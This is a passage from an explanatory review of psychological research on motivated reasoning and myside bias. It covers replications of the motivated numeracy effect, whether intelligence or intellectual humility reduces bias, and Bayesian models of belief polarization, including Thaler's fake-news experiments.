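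The effect has also appeared outside the United States and on other topics. In Sweden, Lind and colleagues gave people invented data about refugees and crime. People with a global outlook were better at reading tables in which immigration reduced crime, and people with a national outlook at reading tables in which it increased crime.

*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) reports a surprising exception. The researchers ran an online experiment in the last days of October 2020, just before the US presidential election, with a final sample of 1,500 Americans. Each participant read one table about skin cream and one about the pandemic. For most, the pandemic table concerned face masks, lockdowns, vaccine side effects or the drug hydroxychloroquine. The researchers had registered in advance their prediction that Democrats and Republicans would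 misread the tables in opposite directions, but they found no significant difference between the parties on any topic.

However, participants weren't reading these tables objectively. Some saw a table, meant to be politically neutral, that compared how often COVID-19 and influenza patients had a dry cough. Regardless of what the data showed, 86% concluded that the cough was more common with COVID-19, which is what most people had heard by then. They seem to have relied on this existing belief, which members of both parties shared.

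This is a problem for the identity-protective thesis, because by October 2020 few things signalled membership in an American party as clearly as a face mask. One possible explanation is that the participants were unusually careful readers, since the researchers excluded 681 of their 2,227 recruits for failing attention checks. That is speculation, and it would not explain why the participants still let prior beliefs guide them on the cough.

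Partisan misreading has therefore appeared on most of the topics researchers have tested, but not on every politically heated one.

### Does skill remove the gap?

On the whole, skill with numbers doesn't seem to make polarization worse. In the experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues, people with higher numeracy scores read the tables more accurately, and the benefit was almost the same whether the right answer suited their politics (a regression estimate of 0.111) or not (0.110). Highly numerate partisans therefore made fewer mistakes than less numerate ones, but the gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome data was about the same for both groups.

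A much smaller experiment, reported in Ballarini and Sloman's *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), found something similar. Ballarini and Sloman gave 76 Brown University undergraduates nine problems each, most of them on political topics such as gun control, affirmative action and training police officers to avoid racial bias. Among students who simply answered the problems, the more numerate were 25 points more accurate on welcome data than on unwelcome data, and the less numerate were 26 points more accurate.

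The other students first chose which of several interpretations best explained the data. For a table, the choices were the two shortcuts and the correct comparison of rates. Among the more numerate students, the accuracy gap between welcome and unwelcome data shrank to 3 points, and overall accuracy rose from 43% to 68%. This fits the idea that they had been stopping too soon, since they could recognise the right method when they saw it, even if it led to an answer they disliked.

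The gap also shrank among the less numerate students, to 11 points, but for a different reason. Their accuracy fell from 28% to 13%, perhaps because the wrong interpretations sounded convincing. People who get nearly everything wrong can't show much of a gap, even if their loyalties are strong. A small gap therefore doesn't always mean little bias, and experiments that compare the gaps of skilled and unskilled people have to account for this.

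Stagnaro and colleagues found a result in the opposite direction on only one topic, gun control. People below the median in numeracy were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited their politics, while those above the median showed a gap of only about 2 points. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and when five topics are examined separately, one may well stand out by chance, so this is weak evidence that skill removes the bias.

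### Does skill widen the gap?

The argument over this claim began in earnest with the Brown experiment. Ballarini and Sloman found bias in their students but no tendency for it to increase with numeracy, and they wrote in their abstract that they had "failed to replicate" Kahan's effect. Kahan objected, and the statistician Andrew Gelman published the resulting emails on his blog under the title *Failure of failure to replicate*.

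Kahan complained that the Brown experiment could not have found the effect even if it were real, because it had too few participants and they were too alike in both politics and numeracy. Steven Sloman conceded that he and Ballarini should have written "conceptual replication", meaning a test of the same hypothesis with a similar procedure, but he stood by the claim that they had failed to replicate the effect. He said they had tried to make up for the small sample by giving each student more problems, and that the results had made him less confident in the general rule. Gelman thought Kahan was right about the wording and suspected that the new data were too noisy to show much.

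A well-known teaching example, which a reader posted beneath Gelman's article, shows why sample size matters so much here. One researcher tests 60 people and finds an effect with a p-value of 0.03. Another tests 20 people, gets a p-value of 0.25 and announces a failure to replicate, even though the two effects are almost the same size. The smaller study didn't reach significance because it had too little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect that exists.

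Giving each person more problems doesn't solve this, as the psychologist Mark Brandt explained in a post for the Cultural Cognition Project. Extra problems help researchers compare one kind of problem with another, because every student answers both kinds. They help much less in comparing one kind of person with another, and motivated numeracy is a claim about how more and less numerate people differ. That comparison depends mainly on the number of people, and Ballarini and Sloman could use only 55 of their 76 students in the main analysis. They acknowledged in the paper that this might be too few.

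The students were also an unusual group in which to look for the effect. Only 1% described themselves as conservative. They averaged 6.25 out of 9 on a numeracy test similar to Kahan's, and nearly half scored seven or more, a level that only about a tenth of Kahan's national sample had reached. Many of the "less numerate" students would have counted as highly numerate in the general population. If the effect appears only when highly numerate people are compared with people who struggle with percentages, a study at a selective university would be unlikely to find it.

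Kahan and Ellen Peters, another author of the original study, responded with *Rumors of the "Nonreplication" of the "Motivated Numeracy Effect" Are Greatly Exaggerated*, in which they reported a similar result from a new and much larger online sample. Independent researchers have mostly been less successful. Stagnaro and colleagues reviewed the published tests in 2023 and counted one independent replication, six failures and three studies with mixed results.

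The successful replication was Nurse and Grant's Australian study, which used data on the risks of climate change. The failed replications include the Brown experiment, one in Western Europe, the Swedish experiment on refugees and two on COVID-19. The Swedish study supports only the claim that people misread unwelcome data, although it is sometimes cited as evidence for motivated numeracy.

The sixth failure came from an experiment that varied how hard the tables were, with 1,202 people recruited online. The researchers reported a flaw in their tables, which was that comparing the two numbers in the top row always gave the right answer. The original experiment had depended on that shortcut failing, so that a numerate person who stopped at a pleasing first impression would be wrong. Because such a person would be right in the new experiment, it couldn't test that part of Kahan's explanation.

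Researchers disagree on how to count some of the results. Stagnaro and colleagues list *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues, among the mixed results. Maguire and colleagues, three of whom worked on it, describe a recent preregistered replication, evidently the same one, as failing to find the pattern. The ten studies are also not fully independent, since two Swedish researchers, Daniel Västfjäll and Gustav Tinghög, co-wrote four of them. A simple count of successes and failures would also be a poor guide because it gives an experiment on 55 students the same weight as one on thousands of adults.

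The experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues carries more weight because they designed it to answer Kahan's objections. He had argued that only a large sample of typical Americans could reveal the effect. Before starting, they checked with one of the original authors that their panel was representative enough. They also registered their analysis in advance, used the original numbers, and had about four times as many people reading political tables as the original experiment did. They found that numeracy made no difference to the political gap, with an estimated change of 0.002 (p = 0.94).

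The result for gun control is less conclusive. Stagnaro and colleagues divided their sample among five topics, so only about 470 people read the gun-control table, compared with roughly 550 in 2013. Their estimate was in the opposite direction to Kahan's but was too uncertain to refute his result by itself. The gap appeared to grow with numeracy, as Kahan had predicted, only for taxation, and that trend was not statistically significant either. The two experiments were also nine years apart, and American arguments about guns may have changed in that time.

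Motivated numeracy could still be real for some issues or in some periods, but the evidence now weighs against it as a general rule. It was important because it was supposed to explain why skilled reasoners are more divided on many kinds of contested questions. Yet across five of the most contested questions in American politics, skilled reasoners showed no more bias than anyone else.

It is still unclear why the most knowledgeable people are often the most divided. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand proposed in 2021 that people who reason well may rely more on their prior beliefs about a subject, but not more on loyalty to their side, so those who started with different beliefs would stay divided. Stagnaro and colleagues tested this too and found that more numerate people were no more influenced by their prior beliefs than less numerate people. However, their experiment concerned a single table,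 while the survey pattern concerns opinions that people have built up over years. Those opinions also depend on what people choose to read and whom they trust, influences the experiment deliberately removed by giving everyone the same table.

All of these experiments also depend on the evidence being hard to read. Ballarini and Sloman presented some of their data as scatterplots, which made the overall trend easy to see. Two of these plots were about heated subjects, police stop-and-frisk searches and crime by undocumented immigrants, and whether a student saw a welcome trend was random. Students still read them correctly 95% and 91% of the time, and the researchers left both plots out of the analysis because students made so few mistakes. Many technical experts would find Kahan's table almost as easy to read as a scatterplot. To detect the same bias in them, an experiment would need evidence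 hard enough for skilled readers to misread.

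## Are more intelligent people less prone to myside bias?

Intelligence seems to give people little protection against myside bias. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reached this conclusion in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* after reviewing experiments in which people produced or judged arguments on subjects they already had opinions about. Most of these tasks have no single correct answer, so people can't rely on calculation, as a numerate person can with Kahan's table.

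Almost all of the evidence supports only the claim that myside bias is unrelated to intelligence, which would mean that clever people are about as biased as everyone else. Motivated numeracy, the hypothesis that bias grows with skill, is a stronger claim. If it were true, clever people would be more biased, and picking the cleverest people for an expert panel would make its judgments worse.

### How do researchers measure myside bias?

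One way to measure myside bias is to count the arguments people give for and against their own position. Toplak and Stanovich (2003), in *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task*, asked 112 undergraduates to do this in writing for three issues. One issue was whether students should pay the full $12,000 annual cost of their university education, rather than about $3,500 with taxpayers covering the rest. A student who opposed the change and listed five arguments against it and two for it would show a bias of three arguments. On all three issues, the students gave more arguments for their own side than against it.

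A lopsided list doesn't prove that the student judged unfairly. The student may have heard more objections than points in favour, and could still give the two points in favour their full weight.

Other experiments ask people to judge evidence. Drummond and Fischhoff (2019), in *Does "putting on your thinking cap" reduce myside bias*, recruited 605 American supporters and opponents of the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law often called Obamacare. Each participant read a news-style article about a study of whether the law had improved young adults' access to health care. The article had two versions that differed only in the result, and they summarised two real studies that used the same method. Participants then rated the study on a seven-point scale for qualities such as how convincing it was and how carefully the researchers had conducted it. They gave it an average of 4.7 when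 the result was welcome and 4.5 when it was unwelcome. In a second experiment, with 870 people, the gap was larger, at 0.6 points.

Agreeing with an argument can affect how people rate it more than its quality does. Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann showed people good and bad arguments for political claims, such as the claim that abortion should be legal. The good arguments gave relevant statistics or causes, while the bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Participants rated the good arguments higher, but whether an argument fitted their existing beliefs made about three times as much difference, according to Hedrih's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (2025). In one experiment, the researchers reordered nearly the same sentences to make muddled arguments for opposite conclusions. Participants on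 the left and right each gave higher ratings to the version that matched their politics.

Researchers also look for myside bias in factual beliefs about people's own habits or groups. Smokers are less likely than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and people who drink more are less likely to accept the health risks of alcohol. After the 2004 presidential election, George W. Bush's voters were more likely than John Kerry's to think that invading Iraq had made the US safer from terrorists. Like the 2004 survey on cultural worldviews, these comparisons don't show how anyone weighed the evidence.

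### One task in full

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, used a task that hides its purpose. Participants read that, according to the US Department of Transportation, a certain German car is eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the people in the other vehicle in a crash, and that the department was considering whether to recommend a ban on its sale. They then rated, on a six-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely no", whether the United States should ban the sale of the car and whether the car should be allowed on American streets, just like other cars.

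A separate group read the same problem with the countries reversed. The dangerous car was the Ford Explorer, an American model, and Germany's transport department was considering the ban. These participants answered the same two questions, but about Germany. The statistic in both versions was real and described the Ford Explorer.

| | German car in the US | Ford Explorer in Germany |
|---|---|---|
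| Would ban its sale | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Would keep it off the streets | 73.7% | 39.2% |

The danger was the same in both versions, but participants were far more willing to ban the foreign car. Part of this gap may not reflect bias, since Americans may hesitate to tell another country what to prohibit. Each person saw only one version, so nobody had an individual bias score. The researchers therefore had to split the sample at its median intelligence and compare the two halves. The gap was no smaller in the more intelligent half.

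### What happens to the bias as ability rises?

The same pattern appears with other methods. According to The Wright Initiative's *Myside bias example*, Stanovich and West's 2007 experiments on beliefs about one's own habits and groups involved more than 1,400 university students and eight comparisons, and gave very little sign that abler students were less biased. Across these and some further experiments from 2008, Stanovich and West found myside bias on 15 questions, and it was not smaller in the abler group on any of them.

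The 2008 experiments, which had more than 1,200 participants, also tested how people judge arguments. Participants graded the reasoning of students who had supposedly thought aloud about abortion or about lowering the drinking age. Experts had rated the arguments roughly equal in quality, but participants gave higher grades to those they agreed with. They also preferred arguments that gave only one side, whichever side that was, to arguments that gave both. Neither tendency was weaker among participants with higher ability.

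Ability does improve other aspects of reasoning. Paul Klaczynski and colleagues asked people to criticise flawed imaginary experiments. People with greater verbal ability wrote better criticisms whether or not they liked the conclusion, but they were also harsher on conclusions they disliked, by as much as people with less verbal ability were. Stagnaro and colleagues later found a similar pattern with numeracy.

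A few results suggest that the bias might grow with ability. In the 1980s David Perkins found that more intelligent people thought of more arguments in total, but that intelligence was much less related to how many arguments they found against their own position. Taken alone, this suggests that more intelligent people produce more lopsided lists of arguments. But Toplak and Stanovich found no relation between ability and lopsidedness in their own students.

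Drummond and Fischhoff gave participants an 11-question test of scientific reasoning. People with higher scores rated the evidence more harshly overall. In the first experiment, the gap between ratings of welcome and unwelcome evidence didn't depend significantly on the score. In the second, it grew by an estimated 0.06 points for each additional correct answer, a result just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). The researchers describe these analyses as exploratory, so the second result is worth testing again with a new sample.

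These studies may understate any protective effect of intelligence because nearly all of Stanovich's participants were university students. Students differ less in ability than the general population does, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation look weaker. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Suppose the correlation between intelligence and myside bias were −0.30 in the whole population, a moderate protective effect, and students' intelligence scores varied 70% as much as everyone's. The standard formula for a restricted range gives a correlation of about −0.21 among the students.

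A study of 112 people could miss an effect of that size, because chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.19 in either direction in a group that small. A study of 1,200 would be unlikely to miss it. Stanovich and colleagues also point out that several of the correlations were "literally zero". The studies are therefore good evidence against a strong or moderate protective effect, but they don't rule out a weak one.

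The narrow range of ability in these studies matters less for expert panels, because someone choosing between qualified specialists wants to know whether the most intelligent people in an already able group are the least biased. The studies came close to testing this, but they can't show whether university students as a whole are less biased than people who never went to university.

### Why do instructions change the result?

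Some biases do vary with ability. One is belief bias, the tendency to judge whether an argument is logically valid by whether its conclusion is believable. In a typical test, people are told to assume that everything that is smoked is good for one's health and that cigarettes are smoked, then asked whether it follows that cigarettes are good for one's health. It does, although the conclusion is false. More intelligent people make fewer mistakes on problems like this.

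Stanovich and colleagues attribute the difference to the instructions. The logic problem tells people to suppose that the premises are true, even if they seem false, and to decide only whether the conclusion follows. The tasks about abortion and tuition fees give no such instruction. Reasoning well in either case requires decoupling, which means keeping one's own beliefs separate from an argument while evaluating it. People need to notice that they should do this, and then they need enough mental capacity to keep doing it. When the instructions tell them to decouple, their performance depends on capacity, which is roughly what intelligence tests measure. Without instructions, most people never try to decouple, so extra capacity doesn't help them.

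The same reasoning explains findings on other well-known biases, such as the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses. BPS's *What intelligence tests miss* reports that framing effects and several similar biases are also largely independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of a problem. Participants who see both versions can notice that their answers should match, and more intelligent participants are more likely to notice this. Reading both car problems side by side would have given people the same clue.

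An explicit instruction can reduce myside bias even when a subtler prompt fails. Drummond and Fischhoff had some participants take the scientific reasoning test just before they read about the health care study, hoping to put them in a critical frame of mind. This did sharpen their reasoning in the second experiment, where 81% of them picked the best criticism of the study from a list, compared with 73% of those who took the test afterwards. They did equally well whether or not they liked the study's result, yet their ratings were as biased as the other participants'. Evidently, people could identify a study's main weakness without using it to correct their overall opinion.

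In a third experiment, with 824 people, the researchers explicitly told one group to apply their scientific thinking to the study's quality and the strength of its evidence. Only this combination of test and instruction reduced the bias. That is encouraging for anyone who collects expert estimates, because an instruction is easy to add. But the participants rated one article about a health law, and the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts or whether it would hold for people whose careers depend on the answer to a question.

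Instructions don't remove the bias entirely either. *Logical ability and motivational mechanisms in argument evaluation* reports a test of 138 people on formal logic problems and everyday arguments. It found that myside bias was markedly stronger for the everyday arguments, as Stanovich's account predicts, but that motivation outweighed logical ability in both.

### Does education help people see their own bias?

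Toplak and Stanovich's experiment on 112 students did find less myside bias among those further into their degrees. These students produced more balanced lists of arguments, even after the researchers adjusted for age and cognitive ability.

The experiment compared different students at one point in time and didn't follow anyone through a degree, so it doesn't show that higher education teaches fairness. Students who dislike considering other views may be more likely to drop out. Universities also train people to write essays that cover both sides, and a student can learn to list objections without taking them any more seriously. Perkins studied the same kind of reasoning in 1985 and concluded that education after primary school makes little difference to it.

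Education could also help by making people more aware of their own biases, though intelligence doesn't appear to do this. The bias blind spot is the tendency to think other people are more prone to bias than oneself. Researchers usually measure it by describing a bias and asking people how susceptible they and others are to it. In 2012 West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich compared people's blind spots with their college admission test scores, their cognitive reflection, how much they enjoyed thinking and how open-minded they said they were. If anything, people who scored higher had slightly larger blind spots.

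More intelligent people think they are less biased than others. They are right about belief bias, where they make fewer mistakes, but not about myside bias, where they do no better. An intelligent expert who sincerely reports having set personal opinions aside may therefore be mistaken, and the expert's intelligence is no reason to trust the report more.

### Does the bias belong to the person or to the belief?

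If neither intelligence nor self-knowledge predicts myside bias, something else must explain why it varies between people. Stanovich argues that it depends mainly on the belief in question. *The Elusive Search for Individual Differences in Myside Thinking* (2022) calls it an "outlier bias" partly because people who show a lot of it on one issue don't necessarily show much on an unrelated one. For example, someone may be fair about nuclear power but very biased about abortion.

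On this account, myside bias depends on how far the belief has become a conviction, an opinion that someone is emotionally committed to and regards almost as a possession. The experiments with more than 1,200 participants support this. The strength and content of people's existing opinion predicted how much they favoured arguments for their own side, but their cognitive ability didn't.

The account also offers a reason why intelligence doesn't reduce myside bias. People rarely arrive at their convictions by reasoning. They absorb many from family and community, and temperament makes some more appealing than others. Stanovich draws on memetic theory, which treats ideas as spreading by being copied from one mind to another. An idea can survive because it spreads easily, whether or not it is true or useful to the people who hold it. Intelligent people pick up convictions in much the same way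 as everyone else, so they have no fewer to defend.

Measurement noise may explain part of this pattern. A bias score based on a handful of arguments is noisy, and noisy scores correlate weakly with everything, including intelligence and scores on other issues. Noise can't explain the whole pattern, though, because it would also have hidden the link with strength of opinion. That link may not always reflect bias. Some people hold an opinion strongly because they know a lot of evidence for it, and they may have good reason to be suspicious of an argument against it.

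If Stanovich is right, testing whether experts are biased in general would be of limited use. A specialist could judge evidence fairly on dozens of subjects and still be partial about one theory they have defended for twenty years. Neither a good record on unrelated questions nor an intelligence test would reveal this.

### Are humble or open-minded people less biased?

Some psychologists still think that the right habits of mind reduce myside bias, and they have studied two in particular. Actively open-minded thinking is the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and to change one's mind when the evidence is good. Intellectual humility is the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong. Researchers measure both with questionnaires. To measure humility, they may ask people whether they would reconsider even an important belief after learning something new.

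The strongest evidence in favour comes from a study of 975 people by Shauna Bowes and colleagues, described in *Greater intellectual humility is associated with reduced political myside bias* (Dolan, 2022). Participants judged whether a Democratic and a Republican candidate, who had each reversed position, were "flip-flopping". They also chose whether the president of the Young Democrats or the president of the Young Republicans should receive a $30,000 scholarship. The student from the party opposing the participant's always had the better grades. More intellectually humble participants treated the two candidates more alike and were more likely to choose the student with the better grades. They were also more willing to read articles that contradicted their views. The link held for people with strong political convictions and was similar for Democrats and Republicans.

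These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in *The Elusive Search for Individual Differences in Myside Thinking* that thinking dispositions don't reduce the bias. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the conflict. Participants who see a Democrat and a Republican do the same thing, or two sets of grades side by side, have a clear hint that fairness is at issue, and people who think of themselves as humble may be especially likely to act on it. In the car problem, each participant sees only one version, so there is no such hint. The study was also correlational, as Bowes pointed out, so it can't show that becoming humbler would make anyone less biased.

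Results for open-mindedness are less encouraging. Kahan and Jonathan Corbin reported in 2016 that Americans who scored high on actively open-minded thinking were more politically divided over climate change than those who scored low. The questionnaires also have problems. In 2019 Stanovich and Toplak criticised their own scale because the wording of some questions about changing one's beliefs had made religious people look less open-minded. They presented this as a lesson in what happens when researchers share the same outlook.

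The conference poster *Myside Bias Can be a Sign of Good Thinking* (Han, Jayawickreme and Fleeson, October 2025) reports three studies in which people high in intellectual humility, actively open-minded thinking and enjoyment of thinking showed more myside bias than others. They were also more accurate in judging arguments for their own side. The researchers suggest that the bias can reflect careful earlier thought, grounded in a person's values. This finding contradicts the one by Bowes and colleagues, though a poster carries less weight than a full published article. It concerns habits of mind, so it isn't evidence that intelligence increases the bias.

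Someone can become more accurate and more biased at the same time. Suppose that one argument for a policy and one against it both deserve 6 out of 10. A careless supporter of the policy gives them 4 and 3, a gap of one point. A more thoughtful supporter gives the favourable argument the 6 it deserves, but also gives the opposing argument 3. The gap is now three points, although the second supporter's ratings are closer to the truth overall. Most measures of myside bias record only the gap. To find out whether an expert judges evidence well, researchers would also need an independent standard of how good each argument is.

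## Is this bias, or reasonable updating from different starting points?

People in rival groups usually differ not only in their loyalties but also in what they have read, what results they expect and which sources they trust. They can therefore respond differently to the same study without any wish to protect an identity. This alternative explanation applies to most experiments on identity-protective cognition, and it matters especially for experts, who often have good reasons to think that some research teams do better work than others.

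Suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, both think there is a 50% chance that a new pesticide kills bees. They then read a report concluding that it does. Ana gives the report a likelihood ratio of 4, so her odds rise from 1 to 4 and her probability to 80%. Ben distrusts the authors and gives it a ratio of 1.2, so his probability rises only to 55%. Neither has made a logical error, since both applied Bayes' rule correctly.

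Ben's ratio can follow from doubts about the authors' honesty. Suppose honest researchers would report harm 80% of the time if the pesticide is harmful and 20% of the time if it isn't, which gives Ana's ratio of 4. Ben thinks there is a 26% chance that these authors are honest and a 74% chance that they would report harm whatever they found. For him, the probability of such a report is about 95% if the pesticide is harmful (0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74) and 79% if it isn't (0.26 × 0.2 + 0.74). Dividing the first by the second gives his ratio of about 1.2.

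More evidence can widen the gap. Suppose another team, which Ben trusts and Ana doesn't, reports that the pesticide is safe. Ben divides his odds by 4 and falls to 23%, while Ana divides hers by 1.2 and stays at 77%. They started in agreement and read the same two reports, but they are now 54 points apart.

### Where does the distrust come from?

Ben may distrust the authors because they belong to a rival school. If so, his arithmetic is still correct, but one of the numbers he put into it comes from group loyalty.

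Ben's other judgments could show whether his distrust is reasonable or comes from loyalty. If he distrusts the team because other laboratories failed to repeat two of its earlier results, he should have distrusted it before he knew its latest findings, and he should be just as wary of a team from his own school with the same record. If he forgives that record in an ally, or starts to doubt the team only after reading its conclusion, loyalty becomes a better explanation. A researcher could check by asking Ben to rate several teams' records with the names and latest results hidden, and again with them visible.

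A simpler test would be to reverse the report's conclusion and see whether Ben trusts it more, but he could trust it more without being biased. He thinks dishonest authors would always report harm, so if this team reported that the pesticide was safe, he would infer that they were honest and give the report full weight. He would believe the same authors when they agreed with his school and discount them when they didn't, which looks just like bias but follows from what he believes about them.

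Long-standing trust is harder to judge. Ben may rely on certain journals because his teachers did, and he may have chosen his teachers partly because he liked their outlook. *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* (Begby, 2022) argues that groups can diverge in their beliefs without any individual being irrational, even if the resulting echo chambers are bad for everyone collectively.

### When should the same evidence drive people apart?

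People who disagree sometimes become more confident in their own views after seeing the same evidence. Psychologists call this belief polarization. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that it can follow from Bayes' rule, although many psychologists have treated it as plainly irrational.

If two people update by Bayes' rule and agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, it can't push their beliefs in opposite directions, because they would use the same likelihood ratio. It can do so when the meaning of the evidence depends on another fact they disagree about. In one of Jern and colleagues' examples, two people walk past an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both see that white is winning. The one who thinks Smith is playing white concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while the one who thinks Jones is playing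 white concludes that Jones is.

They apply the idea to a 1979 experiment in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one indicating that the penalty deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Supporters came away more convinced that it deters crime, and opponents more convinced that it doesn't.

Jern and colleagues suppose that people on each side of the death penalty debate think most experts disagree with them, and that research is unreliable when most experts are wrong. In their model, a study gets the right answer 90% of the time if the expert consensus is correct, but only 50% of the time if it is mistaken. Two studies will then conflict 18% of the time under a correct consensus and 50% under a mistaken one, so conflicting studies are evidence that the experts are mistaken, as both sides already suspected.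 After seeing two conflicting studies, a supporter who starts out 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime should become about 88% sure, and an opponent who starts at 20% should fall to about 12%.

A similar explanation may fit a 1991 experiment by Scott Plous, in which people read about a real breakdown in nuclear technology that operators had safely contained. Supporters of nuclear power became surer that it was safe, and opponents became surer that it was dangerous. People who expect occasional breakdowns even in a safe plant would be reassured that the safeguards worked, while those who think a safe plant wouldn't break down at all would be alarmed.

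Jern and colleagues don't claim that the participants reasoned like this, only that the experiments can't rule it out. To check whether their examples depended on carefully chosen numbers, they filled in their models with random probabilities, and the modeled beliefs diverged in roughly 5% to 12% of trials, depending on the model. Rational polarization is therefore possible under a fair range of assumptions, but anyone who uses it to explain a particular case still has to show that the right assumptions hold there.

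This defence also has a limit. The philosopher Kevin Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, points out that people's beliefs often move in directions they could have predicted. Standard Bayesian reasoners can't expect this of themselves, because their current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. Suppose a student is choosing between two departments that favour opposing theories, and expects to end up agreeing with whichever one she joins. Once she has chosen, if she expects the department's seminars to raise her confidence in its theory from 50% to 80%, she should either be at 80% already or suspect the process that will take her there.

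Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that, under the standard assumptions, differences in background belief or trust can't justify predictable polarization. He thinks such polarization can be rational only when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the right response to it isn't obvious. Evidence about new risks is often ambiguous, so this exception may cover many of the disputes experts take part in.

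### What does switching the result leave unsettled?

Kahan's main answer to the Bayesian objection is the switched-result experiment. But Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) explain in *Bayesian or biased?* that reversing the result changes both whether it suits a person's politics and how plausible that person finds it. People's politics are correlated with what they have read and already believe about an issue, so a result that embarrasses someone's party is usually one they also have reason to find surprising. In one of Kahan's experiments, participants rated a test of open-mindedness after reading that climate sceptics had scored higher on it. A liberal who thinks sceptics are careless reasoners would doubt the test for much the same reason that anyone would doubt a thermometer that read 30°C in a freezer.

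Kahan's geoengineering experiment avoids much of this problem because it varied the stakes and not the result, but his better-known gun control experiment doesn't. The philosophers Kathrin Glüer-Pagin and Levi Spectre explain in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* that this is why his case depends so heavily on the numeracy effect, the finding that the political gap was widest among people who were good with numbers.

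The numeracy effect was supposed to distinguish identity-protective cognition from the rival theory that people disagree because science is hard to follow, but most later attempts to replicate it have failed. Without it, the gun-control result is also compatible with the rival theory. People who couldn't work out the table may have fallen back on what they already believed about guns, and this alone would make liberals and conservatives give different answers.

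Glüer-Pagin and Spectre argue that the effect, even if real, couldn't have shown whether people were biased or updating reasonably. Numerate people may also be better informed, which would give them better grounds for their prior beliefs and for doubting a study that contradicts them. Kahan's explanation is also incomplete. He says that numerate people worked out the gun-control table only if their first impression was unwelcome, yet many of them worked out the skin-cream table with no such incentive. Something must have stopped them from checking a welcome impression about guns, perhaps fear of what they would find.

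### Measuring prior beliefs directly

Researchers can also ask people what they believe beforehand and calculate how far the evidence should move them. Stagnaro and colleagues did a version of this by adjusting for factual beliefs, and most of the political gap remained. Tappin and colleagues went further and calculated the exact probability each person should have reached.

About 500 Americans rated the probability that each of 16 political statements was true. Half the statements were favourable to Democrats and half to Republicans. After rating a statement, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that this signal was correct two times out of three. Once they had gone through all the statements, they rated each one again. The signal has a likelihood ratio of 2, so someone who starts at 60% and sees TRUE should move to 75%. Politically biased people would update too much when the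 signal suited their party, or too little when it didn't.

Tappin and colleagues found little sign of either. People who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection came slightly closer to the correct answers. A second experiment with about 1,000 people gave similar results, although participants generally changed their beliefs less than they should have.

The second experiment has a weakness as a test of identity protection. The researchers asked participants how reliable the signals were, rather than telling them, and used the answers to calculate what they should end up believing. Identity protection, in Kahan's sense, is a distortion of how people judge reliability. If people had rated the signals as less reliable because the signals kept contradicting their party, the calculation would have treated that rating as legitimate. The first experiment avoids this problem because it fixed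 the reliability in advance. But both experiments used statements about less entrenched subjects than gun control, and each signal was a single word, with no argument or evidence for people to criticize.

The researchers also had good reason to record beliefs, not just opinions of the evidence, because people who rate evidence harshly don't always ignore it. They cite a 1987 experiment by Kunda in which women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. These women rated the research more harshly than other people did, but still became much more worried about getting the disease.

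### A message that should change nothing

In *The Fake News Effect* (2022), the economist Michael Thaler tested for motivated reasoning without having to calculate how much people should learn. He gave them messages from which they should have learned nothing about the source. He first asked Americans factual questions with numerical answers. For example, he told them that the US murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the 2016 rate. Participants gave the median of their beliefs, the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

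A computer then chose at random between "True News", which always sent a correct message, and "Fake News", which always sent a false one. The participant read that the answer was greater or less than their guess, and estimated the probability that the message had come from True News. Accurate estimates improved their chance of winning a $10 bonus.

Suppose someone guesses 50, thinking the answer is equally likely to be above or below that number, and then reads that it is greater than 50. True News would send this message if the answer is above 50, and Fake News would send it if the answer is below 50. Since the person considers these equally likely, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the message should not change their trust in the source. The same is true of the opposite message. Strong prior beliefs about crime make no difference, because the guess already reflects them. But a Republican who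 would like to think that crime rose under Obama may be tempted to trust "greater than" more than "less than".

On average, participants thought messages that suited their party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't (95% confidence interval about 8 to 10 points). This main analysis covered 897 participants who preferred one party to the other, and nine political topics, including climate change, gun laws and racial discrimination. The difference was statistically significant for eight of the nine topics and larger among strong partisans. Participants trusted welcome messages more, and unwelcome messages less, than messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States.

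Participants also trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News on political topics. Many people's first guesses were wrong in the direction they preferred, so the true message was often unwelcome.

Thaler repeated the experiment on new participants a year later and confirmed the main results. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, Thaler (2023) found the bias again with a version of the same method, and also that people expect it in others. When participants earned more for seeming truthful, they were 14.5 percentage points more likely to choose a false message for a reader when the false message suited the reader's party than when the truth did.

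A gap of 9 points is moderate. Participants' average trust in the political messages was 57%, so the gap corresponds very roughly to multiplying the odds by 1.45. If Ben discounted an unwelcome report by that factor, a likelihood ratio of 4 would fall to about 2.8, and he would move from 50% to 73% instead of 80%. His distrust is stronger than that, so it would also need some other explanation.

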